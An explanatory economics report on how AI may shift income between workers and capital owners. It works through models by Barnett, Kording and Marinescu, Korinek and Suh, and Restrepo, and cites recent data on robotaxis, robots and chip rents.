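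**Firms that use AI.** Fortune reports that economists at the Bank of America Institute found that recent productivity gains are going to corporate profits. Not all of these gains come from AI, and not every industry has kept them. Food processors' profits have grown more slowly than GDP since 2019, perhaps because competition makes them pass savings on to customers.

**AI developers.** Their profits are somewhere inside the 270% rise for the information industry, but that figure mixes them with much larger established businesses.

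The money is easiest to see among **makers of chips and data centres**. US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023, according to figures that Roytburg cites from the economist Joseph Politano. Buying an imported server adds nothing to US GDP, because the amount it adds to investment is subtracted as imports. Much of the spending therefore becomes income for companies and workers abroad, although US chip designers earn part of it.

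Some of the gains from AI also reach workers in the United States who are not knowledge workers. A manager in Chicago told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centres. Real hourly pay in durable manufacturing, which makes long-lasting goods such as machinery, computers, cars and aircraft, rose by 2.3% over the year to the third quarter, compared with 0.7% for businesses as a whole. Data centres may have contributed, but so may changes in demand for cars and aircraft.

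**AI specialists.** When developers compete for a small number of researchers, part of the profit goes to salaries, for the same reason that scarce chips become expensive. These salaries count as labour income, so they support the labour share even though few workers receive them.

### How competition between AI developers changes the split

Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) describes two possible outcomes in the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. In one, competition makes AI a cheap commodity that small firms can use as easily as large ones, and gains spread widely. In the other, a few developers dominate, and most of the return goes to their owners.

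Barr cites work by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra on why the second outcome is a real possibility. Developers with more data and computing power build better models, which favours the largest firms. Firms also use AI to develop better AI, so a firm that is ahead may extend its lead. Earlier technology companies benefited from size too, but their products were much less useful for developing better versions.

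Competition seems to be holding up so far. Barr said in November that competition had kept access to AI relatively broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

Competition between AI developers does not guarantee that customers or workers benefit. If chips are scarce, the savings go to chip makers even if there are many developers. Barr makes the related point that competition alone would not reduce inequality, because labour and capital markets also affect who gets what.

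### Who owns the companies

Whether higher profits help a household depends on how much it owns. According to Barr's July speech, the top tenth of US households hold 59% of all wealth, the top 0.1% hold 15%, and the bottom half hold less than 3%. Yam News, a Taiwanese news site, reported that Barr put the top tenth's share at nearly three-quarters in November. The two figures probably come from different surveys or definitions. Income is less concentrated, with the highest-earning fifth of households receiving 52% in 2024.

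Ownership of company shares is more concentrated than wealth in general, because the main asset of many middle-income families is a house. In the Federal Reserve's accounts for 2025, the richest 10% of households owned close to 90% of the shares and mutual funds that households held directly, and the bottom half owned about 1%. Shares held through workplace pensions are spread somewhat more evenly.

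Baker calculates that the rise in the profit share since the end of 2024 is worth $460 billion a year, or $3,300 per household. If households received this money in proportion to their wealth, using Barr's July figures, the average household in the top tenth would get about $19,500 a year and the average household in the bottom half less than $200. The gap would be wider if the money were divided in proportion to share ownership. The calculation is only illustrative, because foreign investors own part of US companies and firms do not pay out all of their profits.

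A shift from pay to profits affects workers differently depending on how many shares they own. An experienced lawyer or programmer whose pay stagnates probably has a pension invested in shares, which makes up for some of the loss. Cleaners and care workers usually own few shares, so they gain only if their pay rises or prices fall. Young graduates have had hardly any time to save, and firms have been hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI.

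## What happens to pay if AI can do all desk work but not physical work?

If AI could do all desk work but no physical work, knowledge workers who kept doing desk work would probably earn less, because they would compete with a huge supply of cheap AI. Other workers would earn more, at least at first. They could later lose much of that gain if former knowledge workers moved into physical jobs faster than firms added machines and buildings for them to use.

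### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces its whole output, Y, from desk work, R, and all other work, N. The two combine with a constant elasticity of substitution s:

Y = (0.34 × R^ρ + 0.66 × N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/s.

The weights mean that desk work earns 34% of income before AI arrives. R, N and Y all start at 1. AI then adds 99 units of desk work to the one unit that people do, so R becomes 100, while N stays at 1. If each kind of work earns its marginal product, pay compared with its level before AI is

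desk pay = (Y/R)^(1/s) and other pay = (Y/N)^(1/s).

The example has no capital other than AI, so workers receive 100% of income before AI. Once AI arrives, its owners receive any income that workers do not. All figures in the table except the labour share are multiples of their levels before AI.

| Elasticity s | Output | Other workers' pay | Desk workers' pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
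| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.0002 | 99% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 10 | 31 | 1.4 | 0.89 | 4% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, desk work and other work are strong complements. A building firm with unlimited free blueprints still needs bricklayers. Even infinite desk work could not raise output above 1.52 times its old level (1/0.66). Desk work becomes so plentiful that an analyst who used to earn $90,000 would earn about $20 a year. Almost all income goes to the other workers, because their work is now the scarce input. The owners of AI get very little, because the desk work they sell is nearly worthless.

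With an elasticity of 2, customers and firms can replace much of the other work with cheap desk work, so output grows much more. Desk work's share of income rises from 34% to 84%, but AI does 99% of it, so nearly all of that money goes to AI's owners. Desk workers' pay falls by 59%. Other workers earn four times as much, but their share of income falls from 66% to 16% because output grows sixteenfold.

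With an elasticity of 10, desk work can replace almost any other work. Its price hardly falls as its supply grows, so desk workers' pay drops only 11%. Other workers are no longer scarce, so their pay rises only 41%, even though output is 31 times as large.

Desk pay falls at every elasticity because output grows by less than R when N is fixed. Other workers' pay always rises. The largest rise, about fivefold, comes when the elasticity is a little above 1. Total pay also rises in every row, to 1.5, 2.8 and 1.2 times its old level.

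### If desk workers can change jobs

So far we have assumed that everyone stays in the same kind of work. Suppose instead that all desk workers move to other work and do it as well as the people already there. If all workers earned the same before AI, 34 in every 100 worked at desks, so N grows by about half when they move. Everyone then earns the same again. Pay is 2.3 times its level before AI if the elasticity is 0.5, 3.4 times if it is 2, and 1.4 times if it is 10.

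Switching to physical work therefore turns the desk workers' loss into a gain in all three cases. It leaves the pay of existing physical workers only a little lower than it would otherwise be. With an elasticity of 2, their pay rises to 3.4 times its old level instead of 4.1 times, and in the other two cases the difference is tiny.

This picture is optimistic because former programmers would not be as good at plumbing as plumbers, at least for some years. It also leaves out vans, tools and operating theatres, which could run short when the number of people in physical jobs grows by half.

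### How large the gains in output could be

The 34% weight comes from Matthew Barnett, who estimated in 2025 for Epoch AI what would happen if AI automated all remote work. He multiplied the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that half of the displaced workers would find non-remote work. Output roughly doubled with an elasticity of 0.5 and grew more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. Over a decade, the doubling would mean growth of about 7% a year, and the tenfold increase about 25%. Barnett considers the tenfold figure more likely.

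Workers switching jobs accounts for much of the difference between his doubling and the 1.5 in the table. If half of the desk workers in the worked example moved to physical work, output would reach 1.9 times its old level with an elasticity of 0.5.

Barnett bases his case for a high elasticity partly on the pandemic. About a third of US workers suddenly began working from home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. He argues that output should have fallen much further if in-person and remote tasks were strong complements. When he fitted his formula to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, but he advises readers not to take that number literally.

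Barnett concedes that many tasks may always have been possible to do remotely, and that before the pandemic people went to the office for a small gain in productivity. An accountant who does the same accounts at home has only changed location, which is little evidence that desk work can replace physical work. He replies that in this case AI could take over a larger share of the economy, so the effect on output would still be very large. But this doesn't settle what happens to pay, because desk workers lose 11% of their pay with an elasticity of 10 and nearly all of it with an elasticity of 0.5.

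A published critique of the estimate adds that the tasks that moved online during the pandemic were the ones best suited to it, so they are poor evidence about the rest, and that government stimulus supported output at the same time. The critique also objects to assuming that the elasticity stays constant while desk work grows a hundredfold or more. In its example, an economy has accounting firms and bricklaying firms. Customers switch easily between the two, but neither kind of firm can easily replace desk work with physical work or the reverse. The elasticity for the whole economy starts at about 10, and desk work starts with a weight of 34%, as in Barnett's optimistic case. As AI expands, each firm's need for scarce physical work matters more, the overall elasticity falls below 1, and output stalls at about 2.3 times its old level.

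This objection is convincing because no data exist on changes of that size. It also means that desk pay could hold up fairly well for some years and then fall steeply, as the economy moves from near the bottom row of the table towards the top row.

Barnett's other evidence is a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, which measures how easily one group can replace the other. Most estimates were between 1 and 3, but studies with low estimates seemed more likely to be published, and correcting for this gave a value of about 4. In the worked example, an elasticity of 4 makes output 26 times as large. Other workers earn 2.3 times as much, desk workers lose 29% of their pay, and the labour share falls to 7%. But education is a rough stand-in for desk work, since surgeons and teachers have degrees and work in person.

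The weight is probably too low, because it treats all tasks as equally paid, while desk work pays above average. With Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages as the weight, output in the first row rises to 1.8 times its old level instead of 1.5 times.

### When office workers crowd into physical jobs

The shortage of machines and buildings is central to Kording and Marinescu's *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers anything people can do virtually, and a physical sector, which covers anything that requires physical presence, such as surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court. People and AI produce the intelligence output, while people, machines and buildings produce the physical output. In their model, workers move freely between the sectors until pay is equal in both.

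Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' outputs at 0.6. Nobody has measured this elasticity, so they borrow the value from estimates for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At 0.6 the sectors are complements, so adding more AI eventually stops raising output, which they call intelligence saturation. For example, better lesson plans help a teacher only up to a point.

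Automating desk work affects pay in two ways in this model. The scale effect raises it, because more intelligence output makes physical work more valuable. In their article *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, the two give the example of a restaurant that uses AI for marketing and for ordering food, so that its staff get more done. The reallocation effect lowers pay, because displaced desk workers crowd into physical jobs and each has fewer machines and less space to work with. With the baseline elasticities, the two combine into a simple rule:

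% change in pay = (1/0.6) × (% change in output − % change in the physical sector's share of workers).

Suppose a wave of automation raises output by 4%. If the physical sector's share of workers goes from 50% to 51%, a 2% increase, pay rises by about 3.3%. If it goes from 50% to 53%, a 6% increase, pay falls by about 3.3%.

Since automation raises output, pay can fall only if a growing share of people work in physical jobs. Even then it may not fall, as the first case shows. Kording and Marinescu suggest watching the share of workers in desk jobs for an early warning. In the ADP payroll records, employment has grown a little more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI than overall, which is a faint sign of such a shift. But Kording and Marinescu cite a study which implies that the share of physical jobs such as food preparation has been falling, because firms that don't use AI have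 grown more slowly. If that pattern holds, automation should still be raising pay.

The table shows the path their equations and baseline values produce as AI takes over more desk tasks while the stocks of AI, machines and buildings stay fixed.

| Share of desk tasks AI does | Share of workers in physical jobs | Pay compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | – |
| 30% | 60% | +33% |
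| 50% | 71% | +31% |
| 90% | 93% | +16% |
| 100% | 100% | +7% |

In the model, pay rises quickly at first because AI is used on tasks where it adds a lot of output. Pay then slips back as the remaining desk workers leave. Kording and Marinescu estimate very roughly that computers had already automated 14% of desk tasks by 2018. If so, most of the rise on this path would already have happened.

The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the baseline values, the physical sector's weight in output and the weight of machines in physical work, to show pay rising and then falling. If the physical sector's weight is 0.35 instead of 0.2, pay rises all the way to full automation. The elasticity of substitution between the sectors matters as much. At 0.5, pay at full automation is about a quarter higher than at the start, and at 0.9 it is more than a third lower.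 Easy substitution hurts workers in this model because customers can switch to virtual services from the in-person ones that everyone's job by then depends on.

If the physical sector has twice as much capital (machines and buildings) throughout, pay at full automation is 32% higher than at the start, instead of 7%. Firms would have a reason to invest, since extra workers make each machine and building more profitable, but construction takes time. According to their article, US manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take about two years on average.

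### If AI also becomes more plentiful

In the table, AI learns to do more tasks but the amount of AI stays the same. Kording and Marinescu also simulate a case in which AI takes over all desk tasks within five years while the stock of AI capital doubles every six months. Pay rises throughout and levels off some time after the last desk task is automated. With the baseline values, it levels off at about seven times its level before automation, and only more physical capital or better technology could raise it further.

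If AI capital doubles every 24 months instead, pay rises more slowly but still doesn't fall. If AI grows slowly and the elasticity is above 1 (1.33), pay does fall before full automation, then slowly recovers, this time without a ceiling.

In this model, automating a task affects pay differently from adding more AI. Automation moves people out of desk work, while more AI makes them more productive in whatever work they do. Workers do worst when AI can do most desk tasks but compute is growing slowly.

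### When knowledge workers' pay stagnates or falls

Kording and Marinescu's model has a single wage for everyone, so it describes the average worker. How knowledge workers' pay changes depends on whether they stay in desk work.

The price of AI caps the pay of those who stay in desk work. No firm would pay an analyst $45 an hour for work that AI does equally well for $5. Pay stagnates if the cap settles near current wages and falls if it drops below them. Scarce, expensive compute would keep the cap high, but Barnett's figures suggest that this would not last long. He assumes that one digital worker needs 10^14 calculations a second, so a single H100, an AI chip first sold in 2022, could host about 40. Ten billion digital workers would take the equivalent of 250 million H100s, which he thought possible by the early 2030s.

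The ceiling on desk pay applies only where AI can do the whole job. Desk workers could keep good pay if customers insisted on a person, if the law required a human signature, or if new desk tasks appeared faster than AI learned them. In Kording and Marinescu's model, new tasks for people have the opposite effect of automation. If one desk task is a poor substitute for another, the people doing the last few tasks stay valuable for a long time, but pay then falls more sharply when AI takes over those tasks.

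People who leave desk work gain or lose depending on the pay in the job they can get. Suppose an office worker on $100,000 moves to a physical job that used to pay $50,000, and AI has raised pay there by 33%, the peak in the table above. The new salary is $66,500, a third less than the old one. The worker avoids a pay cut only if physical pay at least doubles. People already in the physical job still benefit from the 33% rise, and someone moving there from a $45,000 office job would earn more even without it.

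The model also leaves out the difficulties of switching jobs. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that laid-off workers often take large pay cuts in the short to medium run, even if average wages rise. An electrician's apprenticeship takes years, and some people are too old or unwell for physical work. Simplification could make the move easier if it reached physical jobs too.

Some highly educated people would gain without changing jobs. Surgeons and trial lawyers do a lot of desk work, but the work they must do in person would become more valuable as desk work became cheap. Some tax policy models make a similar distinction. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), for example, assumes that AI replaces cognitive workers more easily than manual workers and so shrinks cognitive workers' pay advantage.

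### How far physical work is being automated

Other workers gain in these models because AI can't do their jobs. By late 2026, AI still couldn't do most physical work, with driving the clearest exception.

Waymo, Google's sister company, ran driverless taxis in 13 US metropolitan areas from September 2026 (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). State data show 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which adds to the cost of each ride. The data firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis had about 15% of the value of ride-hailing orders in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to a Russian technology site (Darth Sahara 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*).

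Human drivers in these cities seem to be losing some work. Gridwise Analytics (2026), which tracks drivers' earnings, compared five areas that have robotaxis with the whole country. Quartz reports that drivers in the five areas completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. The national fall was 2.6%, so robotaxis might account for the difference of 2.7 percentage points. In Los Angeles the fall was close to 10%, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. Tidmarsh reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (October 2026) that drivers there had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

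These comparisons don't prove that robotaxis are the cause, because the cities Waymo chose may differ from the rest of the country in other ways. A drivers' union in Atlanta also says its members earn less, but it has no combined data and accepts that fuel and insurance costs could be part of the reason, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). However, YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) found that Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 among people who had started using Waymo and people who never had. The Waymo users took more rides in total, so some robotaxi rides may be extra trips. The sample included only 268 Waymo users, all unusually frequent riders.

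Factories are automating steadily. Their stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate the stock doubles about every eight years, while in Kording and Marinescu's fast case AI doubles every six months. US factories installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025, about one for every 4,000 workers in the country. The federation expects annual installations worldwide to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, which would be a steady increase.

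Humanoid robots could do a wider range of physical work because they can use tools and buildings designed for people. Estimates of how many are being shipped conflict. China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese industry report cited in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES reported just over 22,000 shipments for the same period in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026).

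Shipments are a poor guide to how much work robots do. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate by the founder of LinkerBot, a robotics company, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand do any work, with most of the others bought for entertainment. The report also examines the accounts of Agility Robotics, a US maker of humanoids that was valued at $2.5 billion when it listed on the stock market in November. Agility had earned $174,362 in the first half of the year, sold no robots in that period, and had three robots at its flagship customer.

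Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots to ship in 2027, though the buyer is a related company. The warehouse operator GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids made by Apptronik over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Even if both plans go ahead in full, 2,000 robots are too few to affect warehouse wages.

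### How long the gap could last

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a task can be automated once there is enough compute to do it. Physical tasks need far more compute than cognitive ones, because movement is harder for machines than reasoning. In the model, desk work is fully automated after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Between those dates, labour's share of income stays near 50%, because people still do the physical half of the work. It falls to zero once physical work is automated too.

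Those dates depend on an assumption that compute grows by about 22% a year. In the model, automating desk work takes ten times the initial compute, and automating physical work takes 100 million times the initial compute. If compute doubled every six months, as in Kording and Marinescu's fast case, desk work would be automated in less than two years and physical work in about 13. Displaced desk workers could then move into physical jobs for only a little over a decade, instead of eighty years.

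However, robots may be held back by hardware or intelligence rather than compute. Kording and Marinescu treat hardware as the limit, noting that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, far more slowly than the price of AI. A reader of Kording's *Intelligence saturation* objected that robots may mainly lack intelligence, in which case AI that could do all desk work would soon improve them too. AI could also design better robots and the factories that make them. Driverless taxis partly support this objection, since cars already existed but lacked software able to drive them. Plumbing and nursing also need hands, so it is less clear whether better software alone would be enough for them.

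## What happens to pay if AI can do every kind of work?

If AI could do every kind of work, including physical work, workers' share of income would probably fall towards zero, but their pay could end up either well below today's level or above it. In one of the two economic models that have shaped this debate, pay collapses, while in the other, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models compare the future with different starting points.

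Both models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every economically valuable task, given enough compute. Nobody has built it, so the numbers come from theory and simulation.

### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) split all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning how much compute a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground takes far more compute than adding up a column of numbers. As computing power grows, a threshold moves up the ranking. Machines can do every task below it as well as a person, and none above it. The tasks are complements, so the economy needs some of each.

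Pay depends on whether people are scarcer than machines. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, people stay scarce as long as

capital per worker > Φ / (1 − Φ).

Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 61% of tasks automated, which they chose to match a labour share of 66%. With that much capital, people stop being scarce once machines can do 82% of tasks. Some people then work on the same tasks as machines, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does.

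Automation also makes investment more profitable, so the amount of capital grows. The table uses their equations and starting values to show two extremes, one where capital never grows and one where it grows until the return is just high enough for people to keep saving. Pay is shown as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Pay if capital never grows | Pay if capital catches up fully |
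|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 9.8 |
| 99% | 0.36 | about 800 |
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Korinek and Suh prove that the actual path lies between these extremes, however much people save. The high figures in the right-hand column would require enormous investment. At 90% automation, each worker would need about 19 times as much capital as at the start, and at 99%, nearly 2,000 times as much.

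When only 1% of tasks are left for people, their work can be extremely valuable because everything else depends on it. Once machines can do those tasks too, pay drops to about a third of its starting level, regardless of the amount of capital (last row). Pay also peaks in Autor and Kausik's model, at a labour share that depends only on capital per worker.

In the long run, pay depends on how fast automation proceeds. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, if the tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year, pay grows by 2% a year. If they shrink by 9% a year, pay grows by 18% a year, the fastest possible rate. If they shrink faster than that, investment can't keep up and pay growth slows, and if they shrink by more than 18% a year, pay collapses. These growth rates are high because the model assumes very productive capital, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

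### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, two of which involve AGI. They took the dates for those two from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI could arrive in 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | The tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Grows about 2% a year | Rises almost as fast as output |
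| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Growth eventually reaches 18% a year | Rises slightly, then collapses before full automation |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Grows as capital builds up | Collapses early, then starts to recover around year 9 |

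In the two AGI scenarios, pay falls to the 0.36 in the table and stays there while output keeps growing. In the burst scenario, pay recovers because investment catches up and makes workers scarce again. So a large fall in pay lasting several years would not prove that human work had permanently lost its value, though it would still do great harm to people who live on their wages.

Three extensions change these results, and the most pessimistic adds a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, which receives 10% of income. Even with ordinary growth, pay then peaks after about 10 years, and people stop being scarce after about 25. Investment becomes less profitable as more machines share the same resource, so capital stops growing while automation continues.

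Automated research would instead raise pay. Pay after full automation equals the productivity of a unit of capital, which stays constant in the basic model. If AI researchers raised that productivity by 3% a year, pay would regain its starting level about 35 years after the collapse. At 10% a year, it would take about 11 years. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, research speeds up further research until growth becomes explosive, and pay rises with it. They expect fixed resources to limit such growth eventually, but do not model the two effects together.

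The third extension gives workers different levels of skill. Machines overtake the least skilled workers first, and those workers' pay falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. The shrinking group of people who can still do the hardest tasks earns more and more. Average pay could rise for years while most people's pay collapsed.

### People paid for the compute they save

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) instead asks what a person's work is worth when computers could do it but compute is scarce. He assumes that AI eventually becomes able to do every task and that compute, which includes the energy and machines that physical work requires, keeps growing without limit.

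Suppose a computer system can write ten reports in an hour, or make two care visits by controlling a robot. A person can write one report or make one visit in that time. The computer is faster at both, but each visit a person makes frees half an hour of computing, which can write five reports. A person therefore adds five reports an hour by making visits, and only one by writing reports. People should make the visits, and no employer will pay them more for an hour's work than the cost of half an hour of computing.

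This is an example of comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that trade benefits both sides even if one is better at everything. Restrepo explains why AI would eventually make visits too, instead of leaving them all to people. The number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing, so if AI only wrote reports, there would be ever more reports but no more visits. If the economy needs more of both to grow, AI has to start making visits. Once it does, a visit can't cost more than half an hour of computing. Comparative advantage still guarantees people work at positive pay, but it does not make their pay grow with the economy.

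The argument applies to **bottleneck work**, which Restrepo defines as work without which output can't keep growing. As output grows without limit, either the amount of this work or its value must also grow without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. **Supplementary work** can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. It might include crafts, hospitality, literature and, he suggests, academic economics.

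AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Output in the long run is then

Y = A × (Q + H) + N,

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all the people who compete with AI, A is the extra output from one more unit of compute, and N is the value of the supplementary work left to people. A person who competes with AI earns

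pay = A × compute needed to replace that person,

counting the task at which the person saves the most compute. People in supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than this. If they earned more, firms would use compute instead.

The labour share can't exceed people's share of all computing capacity, H / (Q + H), if H includes everyone. People's capacity, H, is roughly fixed and computers' capacity, Q, grows without limit, so the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 (a 2023 figure). If replacing each of five billion workers took 10^17 operations a second, people would still account for almost all computing capacity. If computers' capacity then doubled every year, it would overtake people's after about 19 years, and the limit on the labour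 share would fall below 10% about three years later. The labour share could therefore stay high for a long time and then drop quickly.

Most income would go to the owners of compute. Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of compute as ways to share that income. He discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

### The pay ceiling at today's chip prices

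Restrepo's formula can be used to calculate how much a person could earn in competition with AI. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the price of renting an H100 chip in mid-October 2026 at $2.74 an hour in transactions and at a median of $3.53 in advertisements. Matthew Barnett's figures for Epoch AI imply that an H100 performs about 4 × 10^15 operations a second. The table uses the lower price and a working year of 2,000 hours.

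| Operations a second needed to replace the person | H100 chips | Most the person could earn per hour | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Barnett's assumption) | 1/40 | $0.07 | $137 |
| 10^15 | 1/4 | $0.69 | $1,370 |
| 10^17 | 25 | $68.50 | $137,000 |
| 10^18 | 250 | $685 | $1.37 million |

An analyst paid $45 an hour would keep that wage only if an AI replacement needed at least 16 chips for as long as the analyst worked. If AI needed 10^15 operations a second to do a person's job, it would undercut almost any wage, and if it needed 10^17, it would undercut only well-paid people. Estimates of the brain's computing power cover this whole range, so we can't tell from them whether the ceiling AI would put on pay is above or below current pay. AI may also need much more or much less compute than a brain for the same job. For physical work, the cost of a robot would raise the ceiling.

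The table holds only at today's prices. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for every task, half as many chips could replace the analyst, but each chip would produce twice as much and rent for twice as much. In Restrepo's model, the analyst's pay would not change. It would fall if algorithms improved faster at the analyst's work than at other work. In the care example, if an hour of computing became enough for ten visits instead of two, and reports needed as much computing as before, a carer's hour would be worth one report instead of five.

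### Why pay collapses in one model and not in the other

Restrepo proves that total pay after AGI is at least as high as it was before. The proof imagines a small zone without AI:

1. Take 1% of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, and let them produce as people did before AGI.
2. They produce 1% of the old output, because the model assumes that a smaller copy of an economy produces proportionally less.
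3. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their pay.
4. A competitive market already produces as much as possible, so moving the workers can't increase total output.
5. What they add to the AGI economy, and therefore their pay, must be at least as much as they produce in the zone.

The proof covers workers as a group, so some could lose a great deal while others gained more. It also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AGI would also help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that pay and income from land would still rise in total. That total could rise even if pay fell, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

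Seth Benzell raises a related objection in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast by him and fellow economist Fradkin. He points out that AI might use up the materials people need for their own work, and that investors might put their money into AI instead of tools and training for people. Pay could then fall even if the number of tasks open to people stayed the same.

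The starting point of the comparison matters even more. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute or other capital, so his proof shows that workers earn at least as much as they would without any machines. Today's workers earn much more than that because they use computers, lorries and power tools. Korinek and Suh start from an economy that already has capital, so the collapse in pay they find starts from that higher level. In their basic model, pay after full automation equals what workers would earn with no capital, so it is consistent with Restrepo's result even though it is 64% lower than at the start.

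The two models therefore do not contradict each other. Korinek and Suh's starting point is the relevant one for asking whether pay will be higher or lower than it is now. Restrepo also assumes that algorithms eventually stop improving, so the compute needed to replace each skill stops falling. Without that assumption, pay for particular skills could keep falling, although the proof about total pay would still hold.

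In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that workers would gain if the change started from today's partly automated economy. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that pay tends to fall when machines take over a job's most expert tasks. They question the assumption that output always grows in proportion to people and compute, because rare minerals could run short. The model also does not allow for people spending a growing share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment as they get richer.

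Their last concern is that if a few shareholders owned most of the wealth, they might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work was worth. A proof that assumes competitive markets doesn't rule this out.

### Smooth and jagged transitions

How painful the transition is depends on whether AI's abilities or the compute to use them arrive first. If AI can already do a task but chips are too scarce to use on it, firms switch to AI gradually as compute becomes cheaper. Restrepo shows that total pay rises throughout this kind of transition. A worker's pay may fall for a while as AI takes over one of their tasks, but it doesn't change suddenly, because they have time to move to their remaining tasks. AI takes over the last of those tasks only once the worker's pay has risen to the cost of the compute that could replace them.

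Pay changes abruptly and unevenly during the transition if chips are plentiful and firms are waiting for AI to become good enough. People with an essential skill that AI lacks can then earn far more than the compute ceiling. When AI learns the last task that only they could do, their pay drops at once to the ceiling. Two people on the same salary could see their pay move in opposite directions in the same year, depending on whose skill AI learned first.

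Chip rents may help show whether the transition is smooth or jagged. In a smooth transition, the value of a given amount of compute falls steadily. In a jagged one, it can jump when AI learns a useful new task and firms compete for chips to run it. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, reports that the median advertised rent for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the newest chips it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though the mix of chips on offer also changed. Rising rents for older chips fit the jagged case better, but the evidence is weak because many things affect advertised prices.

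Korinek and Suh describe how a shortage of chips could play out after a sudden burst of progress in AI. At first there is so little compute that people still do the tasks AI has just become able to do, and owners of chips earn very high returns. Pay falls as firms add chips. Once AI does all of those tasks, the displaced people are doing other work, and further investment raises their pay again. Returns on chips then fall to the same level as returns on other investments. Today's high profits for chip makers would therefore not last, even if AI kept improving.

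### Jobs reserved for people

People may refuse to let AI do some jobs that it could do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep pay rising even after AI becomes able to do everything. If society permanently kept a tenth of all tasks for people, pay would range from about a third of its starting level to almost ten times that level, depending on investment (see the 90% row of the table). A government could keep workers similarly scarce by slowing automation, but the lost output would grow over time.

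The high end of that range assumes that the rest of the economy depends on the reserved work. A country with far more AI does not need far more judges or priests. These jobs may be what Restrepo calls supplementary, and their pay would fall if millions of people who had lost other work moved into them. Reserved jobs would support pay best if people wanted much more of the service as they became richer, as they might with nursing or teaching.

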